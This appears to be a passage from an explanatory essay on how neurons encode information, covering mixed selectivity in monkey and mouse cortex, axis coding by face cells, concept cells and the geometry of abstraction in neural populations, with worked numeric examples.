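The fruit problem shows how mixing could help a brain. To test whether brains use it, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed recordings of 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey held a bar and saw two different objects in sequence, each followed by a blank screen. In the recognition task, it then saw a test sequence and had to let go of the bar if the sequence matched. In the recall task, it then saw three objects at once and had to look at the two it remembered, in the order they had appeared. The tasks alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two tasks made 24 conditions.

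Many of the neurons had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One fired when object C came first, and fired more strongly in the recognition task. Another fired mainly to objects A and D, but only when they came second after object C in the recall task. An observer could describe each of these neurons in a sentence, but would need a different sentence for almost every neuron.

Rigotti and colleagues then tested how much information the usual way of classifying neurons misses. Physiologists normally call a neuron selective for the task if its average firing rate across all 12 pairs of objects differs between recognition and recall. The researchers added noise to each neuron's recorded activity until the two averages were equal, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. None of the neurons would then have counted as selective for the task, but a linear decoder that read the whole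 population could still tell which task the monkey was doing. It could also still identify the first and second objects after the researchers had removed selectivity for those.

Suppose neuron X fires one spike in recall trials with object C and in recognition trials with object D, and is otherwise silent. Neuron Y fires one spike whenever the object is C. Each neuron's average is the same in both tasks, but their sum is 2 for recall with C, 1 for both recognition conditions and 0 for recall with D. A readout that classifies sums above 1.5 as recall and the rest as recognition is therefore right in three of the four conditions. It can't be right in all four, because the average sum would have to be higher for recall than for recognition, and when every neuron's average is the same in both tasks, so is the average of any weighted sum. With 24 conditions and enough varied neurons, such a readout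 could be right in 23.

The monkeys' results followed this pattern. At the start of a trial, before any object had appeared, the two tasks were the only conditions and the decoder did no better than chance. Its accuracy rose as the monkey had more objects to remember, and came close to the accuracy achieved with the untouched data.

To measure dimensionality, the group estimated how many yes-or-no divisions of the conditions a linear readout could make. Twenty-four conditions allow 2²⁴ divisions, or nearly 16.8 million, and the dimensionality is the base-2 logarithm of the number the readout can make. On this scale the tetrahedron has a dimensionality of 4 rather than 3, because the readout's adjustable threshold adds a degree of freedom. With enough neurons, the estimate reached the maximum of 24. For simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same amount of noise, it was less than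 8.

The group built the populations behind these figures by combining neurons from different sessions as if they had fired together. It made larger populations by taking real neurons and swapping the labels of the objects, and checked that the swapping did not create extra dimensions.

A population can also reach maximal dimensionality if each neuron fires in just one of the 24 conditions, like a grandmother cell for a combination. An observer could read such a code cell by cell. The group ruled this out in these monkeys, because the typical neuron responded in many conditions and the most selective neurons contributed little to the result. The monkeys' neurons reached the same dimensionality with a code that is much harder to read.

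Dimensionality was linked to the monkeys' performance. In the recall task, 121 neurons had enough error trials for a comparison, and their dimensionality was close to its maximum of 12 on correct trials but significantly lower on error trials. A decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects just as accurately on error trials, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten what they saw. The difference between correct and error trials remained when the researchers subtracted the linear part of each neuron's response, but almost disappeared when they subtracted the nonlinear part.

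This is the best evidence that the mixing is useful to the animal and not just a by-product of untidy wiring, but it is still a correlation. A lapse of attention could disturb the nonlinear responses and separately cause the mistake. To settle this, someone would have to disrupt only the nonlinear part of the activity, which is hard because the same neurons also carry the rest.

### Forty-three regions of mouse cortex

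If mixing serves flexible behaviour, one would expect to find it in the prefrontal cortex. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for it across the mouse cortex in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, using the recordings that Meshulam and colleagues describe. Nature published the final version of the preprint in July 2026, according to *Un estudio revela que la mayoría de las neuronas son generalistas* (Europa Press, 2026). The analysis covers more than 14,000 units in 43 regions, according to *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy* (Posani, 2026).

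In these experiments, a striped patch appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to bring it to the centre and earn water. For a block of trials the patch appears on one side 80% of the time, and then the odds reverse, so a mouse that keeps track of the block can guess where the patch will appear.

The first step was to find out whether the neurons within a region fall into distinct types. The preprint's statistical model predicts each neuron's firing from eight variables: the block, the side and contrast of the patch, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. This gives each neuron a profile of eight numbers, which can be treated as a point in eight-dimensional space. The points would form separate clumps if a region contained, say, choice neurons and whisker neurons, but one continuous cloud if its neurons mixed the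 variables in all proportions.

An algorithm that looks for clumps will always find some, so the group needed a baseline. It scored each set of clumps by how much closer neurons were to members of their own clump than to members of the nearest other clump. It then generated artificial neurons from a single smooth cloud with the same average, spread and correlations as the real data, and scored them the same way. A region counted as categorical only if its real neurons scored clearly higher. In one prefrontal region the profiles seemed to fall into groups, but the artificial neurons scored about as well.

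Three primary sensory regions passed: the visual cortex, the auditory cortex and part of the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. Clustering weakened from sensory to cognitive regions. Even in the three that passed, the groups of neurons did not specialise in single, easily named variables. One group in the visual cortex, for example, followed a combination of the patch's side, its contrast and the mouse's choice.

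Clumps reappeared when the group pooled neurons from several regions, so regions differ. In *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, Lorenzo Posani compares this to a map of voters, where whole areas lean one way but any neighbourhood has a mix of opinions.

There is a mathematical reason to expect that regions without distinct types will have more dimensions. If the neurons formed k groups of exact copies, they would act like k large neurons and could span at most k dimensions. When neurons within a group differ, the limit rises. Posani and colleagues derive the maximum effective dimensionality for M conditions as

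D = MK / (1 + M + K), where K = k(1 + σ²)²

and σ is the amount of variation within a group relative to the spacing of the groups. With 16 conditions and three groups of exact copies, D is 2.4. If the variation within groups is as large as the spacing between them (σ = 1), it rises to about 6.6. The measured dimensionality of the regions agreed fairly well with the formula.

The second measurement, separability, tests what a linear decoder can extract. The group combined four variables (the side, the contrast, the block and whether the whiskers were moving) into 16 conditions. A region that doesn't encode the block can't distinguish conditions that differ only in the block, so an algorithm first merged any conditions that a decoder could not tell apart. This left as few as five conditions in one touch region and all 16 in a motor region. The group then randomly divided the remaining conditions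 into two sets, 200 times, and counted the divisions for which a linear decoder classified at least 65% of trials correctly, where guessing would give 50%. In nearly all regions, the decoder reached this threshold for at least 90% of the divisions.

This is informative because conditions can be distinguishable in pairs without being separable in every grouping. Four conditions along a line, for example, allow only one of the three possible even splits. But because of the merging, the score describes how flexibly a region presents what it encodes, regardless of how much that is. The 65% threshold is also lenient.

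High separability may also be easy to achieve. Posani and colleagues point out that a randomly connected network with suitable settings will probably have representations with close to the maximum possible dimensionality. Frank Rosenblatt's original perceptron, an early artificial neural network, relied on a layer of randomly connected units to make its inputs separable. Anne Churchland, a neurobiologist who helped to produce the mouse recordings, sees this as an advantage of mixing. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, she observes that a brain is easier to build if its wiring does not have to be precise. That would explain why mixing is common, but it also means that finding it everywhere does not show that every region uses it, so the monkeys' errors remain better evidence of use.

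### What turning a wheel can show

Earlier disagreements about specialised neurons were hard to resolve because laboratories studied different species, regions and tasks. The mouse recordings remove those differences, and the experimenters sampled neurons without first looking for striking responses. Liam Paninski, one of the study's senior authors, told The Transmitter that experimenters who lower a single electrode can find a striking cell and easily miss its quieter neighbours, which respond to a range of things.

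However, the mice performed only one simple task, which most had practised extensively. Posani and colleagues acknowledge that using several harder tasks might reveal more distinct groups of neurons, as it does in some simulated networks. Other laboratories had already reported distinct types of neuron in the frontal cortex of rats making decisions. In August 2026, Rediff's *Unlocking Brain's Flexibility* described a study that found clusters of prefrontal neurons performing the same computation in different tasks, on sensory information in one and on planned actions in another. If that holds up, the prefrontal cortex has modules that a study using a single task could miss. These modules would be hard to label by the information they process, because that information changes with the task.

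The study also provides little evidence about concept cells. It covers the cortex but not the hippocampus or amygdala, where concept cells are common. It also excludes neurons that fire less than once every two seconds on average, so the Taj Mahal neuron would have been left out. A mouse neuron that responded only to one cage-mate would have had nothing to respond to in the experiment, and the group would have set it aside with the other neurons that the eight variables did not predict. Those variables explained only about 16% of the variation in a typical neuron's activity.

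Fusi's claim that specialised neurons "are the exceptions" is well supported for the mouse cortex during this task. His group is now working with Ueli Rutishauser's laboratory at Caltech to see whether the same is true of people. Fusi told The Transmitter that neurons might behave differently in more emotional, realistic situations.

### What mixing costs

Mixing makes a population more sensitive to disturbance. A neuron that combines the task's variables nonlinearly will usually combine them with other things too, such as thirst or restlessness, so its response to the same object varies from trial to trial. Rigotti and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that this variation affects strongly nonlinear neurons more than pure ones, and they call nonlinear mixing the most useful but also the most fragile kind of selectivity. This fits the monkeys' error trials, in which the nonlinear part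 of the code was lost while the linear part remained.

Applying what one has learned to a new situation also becomes harder. Suppose the mouse's brain had a separate neuron for each of the four combinations of breath and fruit. A readout could learn to detect strawberries when the breath smelled of banana by giving weight to the neuron for that combination. When the breath smelled of strawberry, a different neuron would fire, and the readout would have to learn to detect strawberries again. With neuron b, which fires for the fruit whatever the breath smelled of, the readout would have to learn only once. The trade-off is not absolute, because a population can keep a variable in an abstract format, in which one readout works across conditions, and still allow nearly every division.

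The most serious difficulty is the number of neurons that maximal dimensionality requires. V yes-or-no variables can combine into 2^V situations, and a population needs about one neuron for each. Ten variables require about a thousand neurons, twenty require about a million, and thirty-seven would require about 137 billion, more than a human brain contains. The problem doesn't appear in laboratory tasks because they involve only a handful of variables. Rigotti and colleagues found maximal dimensionality for 24 conditions, but that result can't hold for everything an animal knows.

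Tye and colleagues reply that the brain never has to mix every variable at once. A mouse can use the smell on another mouse's breath to choose food, but doesn't need it to find its way home. If 20 variables divide into two tasks of ten variables each, the brain needs 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 2,048 neurons instead of 1,048,576. This requires gating, a mechanism that selects which variables are mixed and passed on to the readout at a given moment. Careful wiring could do this but may be hard to learn. They suggest two quicker mechanisms that could work together. Rhythmic electrical waves raise and lower the excitability of millions of neurons in step, and could temporarily group some of them. Chemical signals called neuromodulators could amplify particular groups, because neurons differ in which receptors they carry.

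The arithmetic shows that something must limit the mixing, but not that these mechanisms do. A brain can also use fewer neurons by discarding information. Miller has since emphasized this more, and Barrett and Miller (2026) describe the cortex as compressing signals into fewer dimensions, losing detail that the brain must later infer.

Gating would make the code harder for an outsider to read. If the variables a neuron mixes depend on what the animal is doing, a complete description of the neuron in one task may be wrong in the next. A decoder trained on labelled examples from one task could fail in another for the same reason, even though the animal still had the information and its neurons had not been rewired.

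## The case that neurons measure features and do not name things

A neuron with no obvious label can still follow a simple rule. Its firing rate may indicate where the thing the animal sees lies along one direction in a space of features, much as the height of the mercury in a thermometer indicates the temperature. The best evidence comes from face-selective cells in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region of the temporal lobe important for recognising objects by sight. The rule these cells follow can be written as a one-line equation but is often hard to put into words.

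### A face as fifty numbers

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, began by turning faces into coordinates. They marked 58 landmarks on frontal photographs of 200 people and used the landmarks' positions to describe the shape of each face. They then warped every photograph until its landmarks matched the average positions, and called the remaining differences, such as hair colour, appearance. Using a statistical method called principal component analysis, they found the 25 directions in which the faces differed most in shape and the 25 in which they differed most in appearance. Each face became a point in a 50-dimensional space with the average face at its origin, and software could draw realistic faces for points between those of the photographed faces.

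The researchers drew 2,000 new faces this way and showed them to two monkeys. They recorded from 205 cells in the face patches, small areas that in brain scans respond much more to faces than to other things. About half of the cells were in the anterior medial patch (AM), which seems to be the last stage of face processing in this cortex.

To find a cell's preferred axis, they multiplied each face's coordinates by the number of spikes it drew, added up the results and divided by the total number of spikes. The axis runs from the average face towards the resulting point. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024) gives the rule as

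r = c·f + c₀

where r is the cell's response, f is the list of the face's coordinates, c is a list of weights that defines the axis, and c₀ is a constant. Firing did rise steadily along the axis, from one extreme to the other.

A firing rate that rises along an axis does not by itself show that the cell measures a feature, because a cell that stored one particular face would also fire more as faces moved towards that face. Changing a face at right angles to the axis can distinguish the two. A cell that measures the feature should keep firing at the same rate, while a cell that stores a face should fire less the further the face moves from the stored one.

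Suppose faces vary in only two dimensions, width (x) and eyebrow heaviness (y), both measured relative to the average. Cell 1 fires at 20 + 3x + 4y spikes per second and cell 2 at 20 + 4x − 3y. A third cell stores Ana's face. It fires at 26 spikes per second for her face and four fewer for each unit of distance from it.

| Face | x | y | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Stored-Ana cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
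| Ana | 2 | 0 | 26 | 28 | 26 |
| Berta | −2 | 3 | 26 | 3 | 6 |
| Cleo | 4 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 18 |
| Average face | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 18 |

Ana has a broad face with ordinary eyebrows and Berta a narrow face with heavy ones. They are easy to tell apart, but cell 1 fires at the same rate for both because the step from Ana to Berta, (−4, 3), is at right angles to the cell's axis, (3, 4). Their dot product is −4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 0.

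The monkeys' cells behaved like cell 1. In the most direct test, Chang and Tsao worked out a cell's axis while recording from it, then drew 144 faces that varied both along the axis and across it. In 22 cells, firing varied on average only 8.5% as much across the axis as along it. They also used each model to predict responses to 100 faces left out of the fitting. The axis model explained 57% of the variation and the stored-face model 42%. Because the cells are noisy, even a perfect model could have explained only about 71%.

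Some AM cells respond to very few faces, whichever way the head is turned, and researchers had suspected that these cells stood for individuals. The cells follow the same rule, except that their firing stays low until a face lies far out along the axis. This explains why such a cell may respond to several people who look nothing alike. An experimenter with only a few dozen photographs could easily conclude, wrongly, that the cell stood for one of those people.

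### Reading the faces back

An observer who knows the axes can calculate the face from the firing rates. If cells 1 and 2 fire at 26 and 28, then 3x + 4y = 6 and 4x − 3y = 8, and the only solution is Ana's face, x = 2 and y = 0. With 50 coordinates and noisy cells, Chang and Tsao needed more neurons and a statistical fit. They trained a linear decoder on 1,999 faces, had it estimate the coordinates of the remaining one, and drew the face from the estimate. Among 40 faces, the correct one was closest to the estimate about 75% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. They also asked 78 people which of two faces a reconstruction resembled more, and they chose correctly 88% of the time when the other face was random and 70% when it was the closest match among 39 others.

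This code is readable with known labels, as defined earlier, because the decoder learned from faces whose coordinates the experimenters already had. Whether it is readable cell by cell depends on whether a list of weights counts as stating a cell's meaning. The list describes the cell's rule exactly, but the rule usually can't be put into words, because the average cell was sensitive to about six of the 50 coordinates and most coordinates changed several parts of the face at once. The first shape coordinate, for example, changed the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes together.

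The observer also has to choose suitable coordinates. When Chang and Tsao replaced theirs with 50 coordinates taken directly from pixel brightness, the axis model explained only about 30% of the variation. The same cells would have looked more complicated to someone who had started with pixels.

In the terms of the previous section, cells 1 and 2 have linear mixed selectivity, which adds no dimensions for a readout to use. Chang and Tsao answer that faces already differ in so many ways that a linear code is enough. They trained a simple network to identify any one of 200 faces from the responses of 200 simulated cells. Cells with stored faces worked better than cells with axes when faces varied in only a few dimensions, but the advantage disappeared above six. With only ten cells, those with axes worked better above three dimensions.

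Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on the paper, call the idea that a single neuron fires for a single face a straw man, since researchers had long proposed that populations of cells identify faces. This is a fair objection to the claim that the experiment overturned a common belief. It weakens the result itself less, because the stored-face cells in the comparison responded in a graded way to many faces, not to just one.

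*Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers swapped the eyes, mouths, heads and bodies of photographed macaques. Cells in AM and a neighbouring patch responded mostly to individual parts and hardly at all to combinations. A weighted sum can describe these cells too, but if one cell mainly follows the eyes and another the mouth, some of the axes may correspond to parts with ordinary names after all. Coordinates that change the whole face at once would hide that correspondence.

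### Object space and the "face cell"

In 2020 Pinglei Bao, Doris Tsao and colleagues extended the idea from faces to objects in general. Objects have no common set of landmarks, so the researchers took the coordinates from AlexNet, an artificial neural network trained to classify photographs. Each picture produces a list of activations in one of the network's late layers, and the two directions in which these lists vary most define a map called object space. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* (2025) explains that faces, fruits and animals fall in different sectors of this map. The inferotemporal cortex has a similar layout, with the face patches in the part that corresponds to one quadrant. The picture sets made for this work have names like "stubby objects" and "spiky objects", and English probably has no more exact names for some of the sectors.

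On this account, a face cell is a cell whose axis happens to point towards faces. It should therefore also respond to other objects, more strongly the further they lie in that direction. Vinken, Prince and colleagues tested this with hundreds of objects in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific* (2023). A cell's responses to non-face objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces, and colour and simple shape could not explain this relationship. Those responses also revealed aspects of the cell's tuning that its responses to faces alone did not. The term "face cell" would therefore describe the images that drive the cell most strongly rather than what it measures.

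If one general axis explains everything a cell does, experimenters should find the same axis whether they map it with faces or with other objects. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, mapped cells with 1,525 faces and 1,392 objects and found that each cell's two axes were essentially unrelated. They then repeated the analysis in 20-millisecond windows. From about 50 to 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, a cell's face axis agreed with its object axis, and both pointed towards faces. Then, in less than 20 milliseconds, the cells switched together. In 62% of cells in the middle face patch, the face axis reversed direction on the map of object space, and the cells became sensitive to new details that distinguish one face from another. Pictures of objects did not cause this switch, and neither did pictures of animals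 with their heads hidden, although some of these produced stronger responses than some faces did.

Both sides of the dispute were therefore right about part of the response. The cells start with a general code that is good for detecting a face, then switch to a specialized one that is good for telling faces apart. Chang and Tsao had counted spikes from 50 to 300 milliseconds, so their single axis for each cell blends the two codes. The codes differ so much that when Shi and colleagues trained a decoder on the early responses and applied it to the late ones, it failed completely to reconstruct the faces. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay argues for abandoning strict definitions of tuning, in which a cell always responds to the same stimuli in the same way.

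All these experiments used pictures that people had chosen or designed. Binxu Wang told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that calling a cell a "cat neuron" or a "face neuron" can be useful but "can also be a trap", since researchers may never show the patterns that drive it best. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) used a computer to generate pictures, measure how strongly a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex responded to each, and generate the next batch from the results. Two generators ran side by side, one producing textures with no recognisable objects and the other producing realistic objects.

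In the primary visual cortex, the search for textures that raised the firing rate succeeded in all ten sessions, while the search for objects never succeeded. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, the two searches did about equally well, with 67 and 65 successes in 106 sessions. At one site there, the object generator produced a bird-like creature on grass and the texture generator produced a brown curved surface. The two images drove the site about equally, and they seemed to share a curved edge, which in one image was the bird's neck. An experimenter who used only photographs might have concluded that the site responded to birds.

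Wang and Ponce conclude that such neurons respond to local patterns that recur in many objects. But the paired pictures resembled each other only weakly. When Wang and Ponce mapped which parts of each picture mattered to the neuron, the typical correlation between maps was only 0.13 for the same site and almost zero for different sites. They also found that a neuron's response could look like a ramp or a bell-shaped hill, depending on how close the pictures came to the ones it preferred. A ramp may therefore be one side of a hill whose top the experimenters never reached, so the flat responses across the axis are better evidence than the ramp that the neurons measure features.

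### Features in the human temporal lobe

Human visual cortex also seems to code objects along axes. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* (2026) reports axis coding in 41% of recording channels in the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, and 44% in the right. Some of the axes were easy to name, including one that ran from natural to artificial objects and another that followed how animate the object was.

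Concept cells are in the medial temporal lobe, further along the visual pathway, and the axis code does not seem to extend that far. *Task Modulation of Single-Neuron Activity in the Human Amygdala and Hippocampus* (2022) looked for neurons there whose firing was a weighted sum of simple facial features, such as face shape and skin tone. With the best of its three models, about 6% of neurons passed a test that 5% would pass by chance.

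Cao and colleagues (2025) propose a different kind of feature code. They contrast cells that stand for one person's identity with cells that respond to visual features, and argue that some neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus fire to several people because their faces share features. These faces lie close together in a region of feature space, and the neuron responds to that region. Its firing falls off in every direction, as it does for the stored-Ana cell, so the code is not an axis. But the region can hold several people, so a neuron that responds to only one of the celebrities in an experiment could still be a feature neuron. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala and hippocampus* (2025) takes up the same question for objects, and notes that it is still largely unknown how the highly selective cells in these areas arise.

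Recordings from people listening to speech also challenge the idea of concept cells. In a vector code, the meaning of a word is a list of numbers, here the firing rates of many neurons, and words with similar meanings have similar lists. The University of Oxford's *The neural code for semantics during language comprehension* announces a talk on recordings from hundreds of hippocampal neurons in people listening to stories. According to the study's abstract, which the Lifeboat Foundation reprints, each neuron responded to words from several unrelated categories, and the distance between the population's responses to two words tended to grow with the difference in their meanings. In *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) borrow the term "polysemanticity" from research on artificial networks, where it describes units that respond to several unrelated things.

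In a 2026 paper in *Cell*, described in Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages?*, the same group reports that a bilingual person's two languages share the pattern of relationships among concepts across the population of neurons. Yan says in Baylor College of Medicine's *From the Labs* that the brain does not appear to rely on one-to-one translation cells, which would fire both to a word and to its translation. One might expect such cells if single neurons stood for concepts.

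The finding about distances is weaker evidence against concept cells than it may seem, because related words will also produce similar population responses if related concepts share some of their cells, as Arruda and Quian Quiroga suppose. The finding that single neurons respond to unrelated words is harder to reconcile with their view. Even so, a story contains mostly common words, so a concept cell for a patient's sister might have nothing to respond to.

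### How features could become identities

Defenders of concept cells can accept the axis code. Quian Quiroga, one of them, told Scientific American that face-patch neurons "don't encode particular people at all; they just encode certain features". Defenders can hold that the visual cortex measures the face and the medial temporal lobe then converts the measurements into an identity. *Simple and complex cells revisited* describes such a model, in which features from the inferotemporal cortex reach the hippocampus and combine with other information, such as speech, to form an abstract concept of a person.

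The conversion is fairly easy in principle. A downstream neuron could add the firing rates of cells 1 and 2 and fire if the total exceeds 50. It would fire for Ana (54) and not for Berta (29) or the average face (40), but it would also fire for Cleo (68), whose face lies further out in the same direction. Suitable weights and thresholds can separate Ana from Cleo if a similar neuron for Cleo competes with the first and only the stronger response survives. Chang and Tsao call it trivial to build identity cells from axis cells by such competition, and were surprised to find none in the face patches. They suggest that the brain measures objects in one place and identifies them in another, and mention that the "Jennifer Aniston" cells might use the measurements.

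The timing fits this account, since the face patches have switched to their more detailed code by about 120 milliseconds, well before concept cells typically start firing. Concept cells' responses to written names also fit it, because no position in a space of faces could explain them.

This defence works better for the face patches than for the feature neurons that Cao and colleagues describe, which are in the region where the conversion should be complete. A defender can still call these neurons an intermediate stage. Written names provide a test, because a neuron that responds to facial features should not respond to a name. Most of the single-picture neurons that Niediek and colleagues recorded did not respond to the name. Some of them may be concept cells that respond poorly to text, but their responses to pictures alone cannot rule out that they respond to features.

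## The case that order in the population makes mixed codes readable

A population of neurons can encode a variable clearly even if no single neuron tracks it. In the invented film example, neither neuron 2 nor neuron 3 stands for kitchens, but the sum of their firing rates distinguishes kitchens from gardens. On a plot of one neuron's rate against the other's, "kitchen" is the direction in which both rates rise together. With a thousand neurons, the plot would have a thousand axes, and "kitchen" could still be one direction.

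Stefano Fusi argues that neurons must mix variables, but that the patterns across the whole population can still be orderly. Many neuroscientists now work at the population level. In *The geometry of cognition*, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) call population activity a common language for experimenters, modellers and engineers of brain implants, though they still consider the study of single neurons essential for interpreting selectivity.

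### Testing a readout where it was never trained

The table repeats the firing rates of neurons 2 and 3 and adds three invented neurons whose responses follow no pattern.

| Scene | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, day | 16 | 8 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Garden, day | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Kitchen, night | 8 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Garden, night | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

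Suppose an observer trains a linear readout to detect kitchens using only daytime scenes. The natural choice is to weight each neuron by the difference between its two daytime rates and to put the threshold halfway between the two totals. The difference is 8 for both neuron 2 and neuron 3, so the readout adds their rates and compares the sum with 16. At night the sum is 24 for the kitchen and 8 for the garden, so the readout classifies both correctly even though it was not trained on any night scenes.

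For neurons 4, 5 and 6, the daytime differences are 16, −8 and 0. The readout doubles neuron 4's rate and subtracts neuron 5's, which gives 48 for the kitchen and 8 for the garden. At night both scenes give 0, which is below the threshold of 28, so the readout classifies both as gardens and is right half the time, the same as guessing.

The three neurons do carry the information, because their rates add up to 24 in both kitchens and 16 in both gardens. An observer with labelled scenes from day and night could therefore find a readout that always works. The sum also separates the two daytime scenes, but an observer with only those scenes would have no reason to choose it over other readouts that separate them. The four patterns of neurons 2 and 3 form a square, whose opposite sides are parallel. The patterns of neurons 4, 5 and 6 form a lopsided tetrahedron. This shape allows all 16 yes-or-no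 divisions of the scenes, but training a readout along one edge doesn't help it along another.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, turned this into a measurement. They trained a linear decoder for one variable on some conditions, tested it on the others, and averaged the accuracy over all the ways of choosing which conditions to leave out. They called the result cross-condition generalisation performance. A variable is in an abstract format if this score is clearly higher than it would be for patterns placed at random. The tetrahedron fails this test, although it passes the usual one, which is easier because it holds back some trials from every condition and so never tests the decoder on a new condition.

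"Abstract" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech, because the direction only has to hold across changes in the variables the experimenter varied. If every kitchen in the film had white tiles, a direction for white tiles would look like a direction for kitchens.

A second measure, the parallelism score, compares the directions themselves. By day, the step from garden to kitchen is (8, 8) for neurons 2 and 3, and at night it is (8, 8) again. The cosine of the angle between two steps u and v is

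cos θ = u·v / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 for parallel steps and 0 for steps at right angles. For neurons 2 and 3 it is 1. For neurons 4, 5 and 6 the steps are (16, −8, 0) and (8, 16, −16), whose dot product is 128 − 128 + 0 = 0. With eight conditions split four against four, there are four steps and six angles between them, and the score is the average of the six cosines. There are also 24 ways to pair the conditions on one side with those on the other. Bernardi and colleagues try them all and keep the highest average, so that they don't have to assume which conditions belong together.

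The score needs no trained decoder, which helps when data are scarce, but it does not measure noise or the lengths of the steps. Two steps can be perfectly parallel while one is so short that a readout trained on the longer step puts both ends of the shorter one on the same side of the threshold.

### A hidden rule in two monkeys

Bernardi and colleagues trained two monkeys to hold down a button while one of four fractal images appeared. The monkey then had to release the button for two of the images and keep holding it for the other two. Correct responses to two of the images earned a drink. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules changed without warning. The correct action reversed for every image, and two of the images also changed in whether a correct response earned a drink. The four images and two sets of rules, called contexts, make eight conditions. In the trials the group analysed, nothing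 on the screen showed which context was in force.

The monkeys inevitably did badly on the first image after a switch. But they then did better than chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules, so they were using one mistake to infer that the rules had changed for every image.

The group recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus and 749 in two prefrontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. Eight conditions can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, and each division is a possible variable. Three have obvious names: context, value (whether the trial brought a drink) and action. The other 32 are mostly arbitrary groupings. Just before an image appeared, a decoder could recover most of the 35 variables from each area, but very few were in an abstract format. Context and the previous trial's value were abstract in all three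 areas, and the previous action was abstract in the two prefrontal areas. In the hippocampus, a decoder could recover the previous action, but not in a way that carried over to new conditions.

This is encouraging for an observer, because the measure picked out the variables that mattered to the task even though a decoder could read many other divisions nearly as well. But the experimenters had already sorted the trials into eight conditions. With 16 conditions, there would be 6,435 ways to divide them into two equal groups, and each would need testing.

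The format also changed after the image appeared. In a 900-millisecond window starting shortly afterward, a decoder could still identify the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on conditions left out of its training fell to chance. Bernardi and colleagues suspect that the monkey was then combining context with the image to choose an action, which requires nonlinear mixing. They could not confirm this because the choice followed the image too quickly to analyze separately. If they are right, a direction found before the image appears may be useless half a second later.

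Cross-condition accuracy for context, measured mostly before the image appeared, was lower on trials when the monkeys went on to make a mistake, by about 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and 7 in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding of context did not differ significantly, and the group concludes that behaviour depends on the format in which context is encoded. But ordinary decoding also fell, by about 7, 6 and 5 points, and missed significance largely because its estimates were much noisier. The monkeys may therefore have had less information about the context on those trials.

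Walters (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, a commentary on the preprint, asks how to tell context from time, since the trials of each context come in a block. A slow drift in firing would make neighbouring trials look alike. Drift probably can't explain the whole result, because the contexts alternated many times in a session and a drift would not reverse at every switch. Experiments with people provide a better control, because some participants never worked out that there were contexts.

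### Orderly and high-dimensional at once

When the square is perfect, no linear readout can separate one diagonal pair of corners from the other, as shown earlier with the exclusive-or problem. Neurons 2 and 3 therefore can't support a response to "kitchen by day or garden by night". Bernardi and colleagues point out that bending the square a little solves this.

If we add a neuron 7 that fires at 8 spikes per second in kitchens by day and is otherwise silent, it lifts one corner of the square out of the plane and makes the missing division possible, as the third neuron did in the fruit problem. The order also survives, so a kitchen readout trained by day still works at night. The readout adds all three rates, which gives 32 for the kitchen and 8 for the garden by day, and sets its threshold at 20. At night the sums are 24 and 8, which still fall on the correct sides of the threshold. But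 the corner can't be lifted too far. If neuron 7 fired at 12 spikes per second, the same training would produce a readout that missed kitchens at night.

The monkeys' neurons seem to use a compromise of this kind. Decoding accuracy, averaged over all 35 divisions, was between 70% and 75% before the image and nearly 90% after it. The group also simulated a perfectly orderly code, with the eight patterns at the corners of a box, and adjusted the box until context, value and action generalised as well as in the real data. In every simulated run, average accuracy over the 35 divisions was lower than it was for the monkeys' neurons. Neurons selective for a single variable were rare, and the abstract format didn't depend especially on them.

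Whether such a code counts as high-dimensional depends on the definition. With neuron 7 added, a readout can make all 16 possible divisions of the four scenes, so the dimensionality is at its maximum by the measure Rigotti and colleagues used for their monkeys. But two directions account for about 96% of the variation in the three neurons' average rates, so someone who counts only the large directions would call the code two-dimensional. Bernardi and colleagues found the same discrepancy in their recordings, most clearly before the image appeared.

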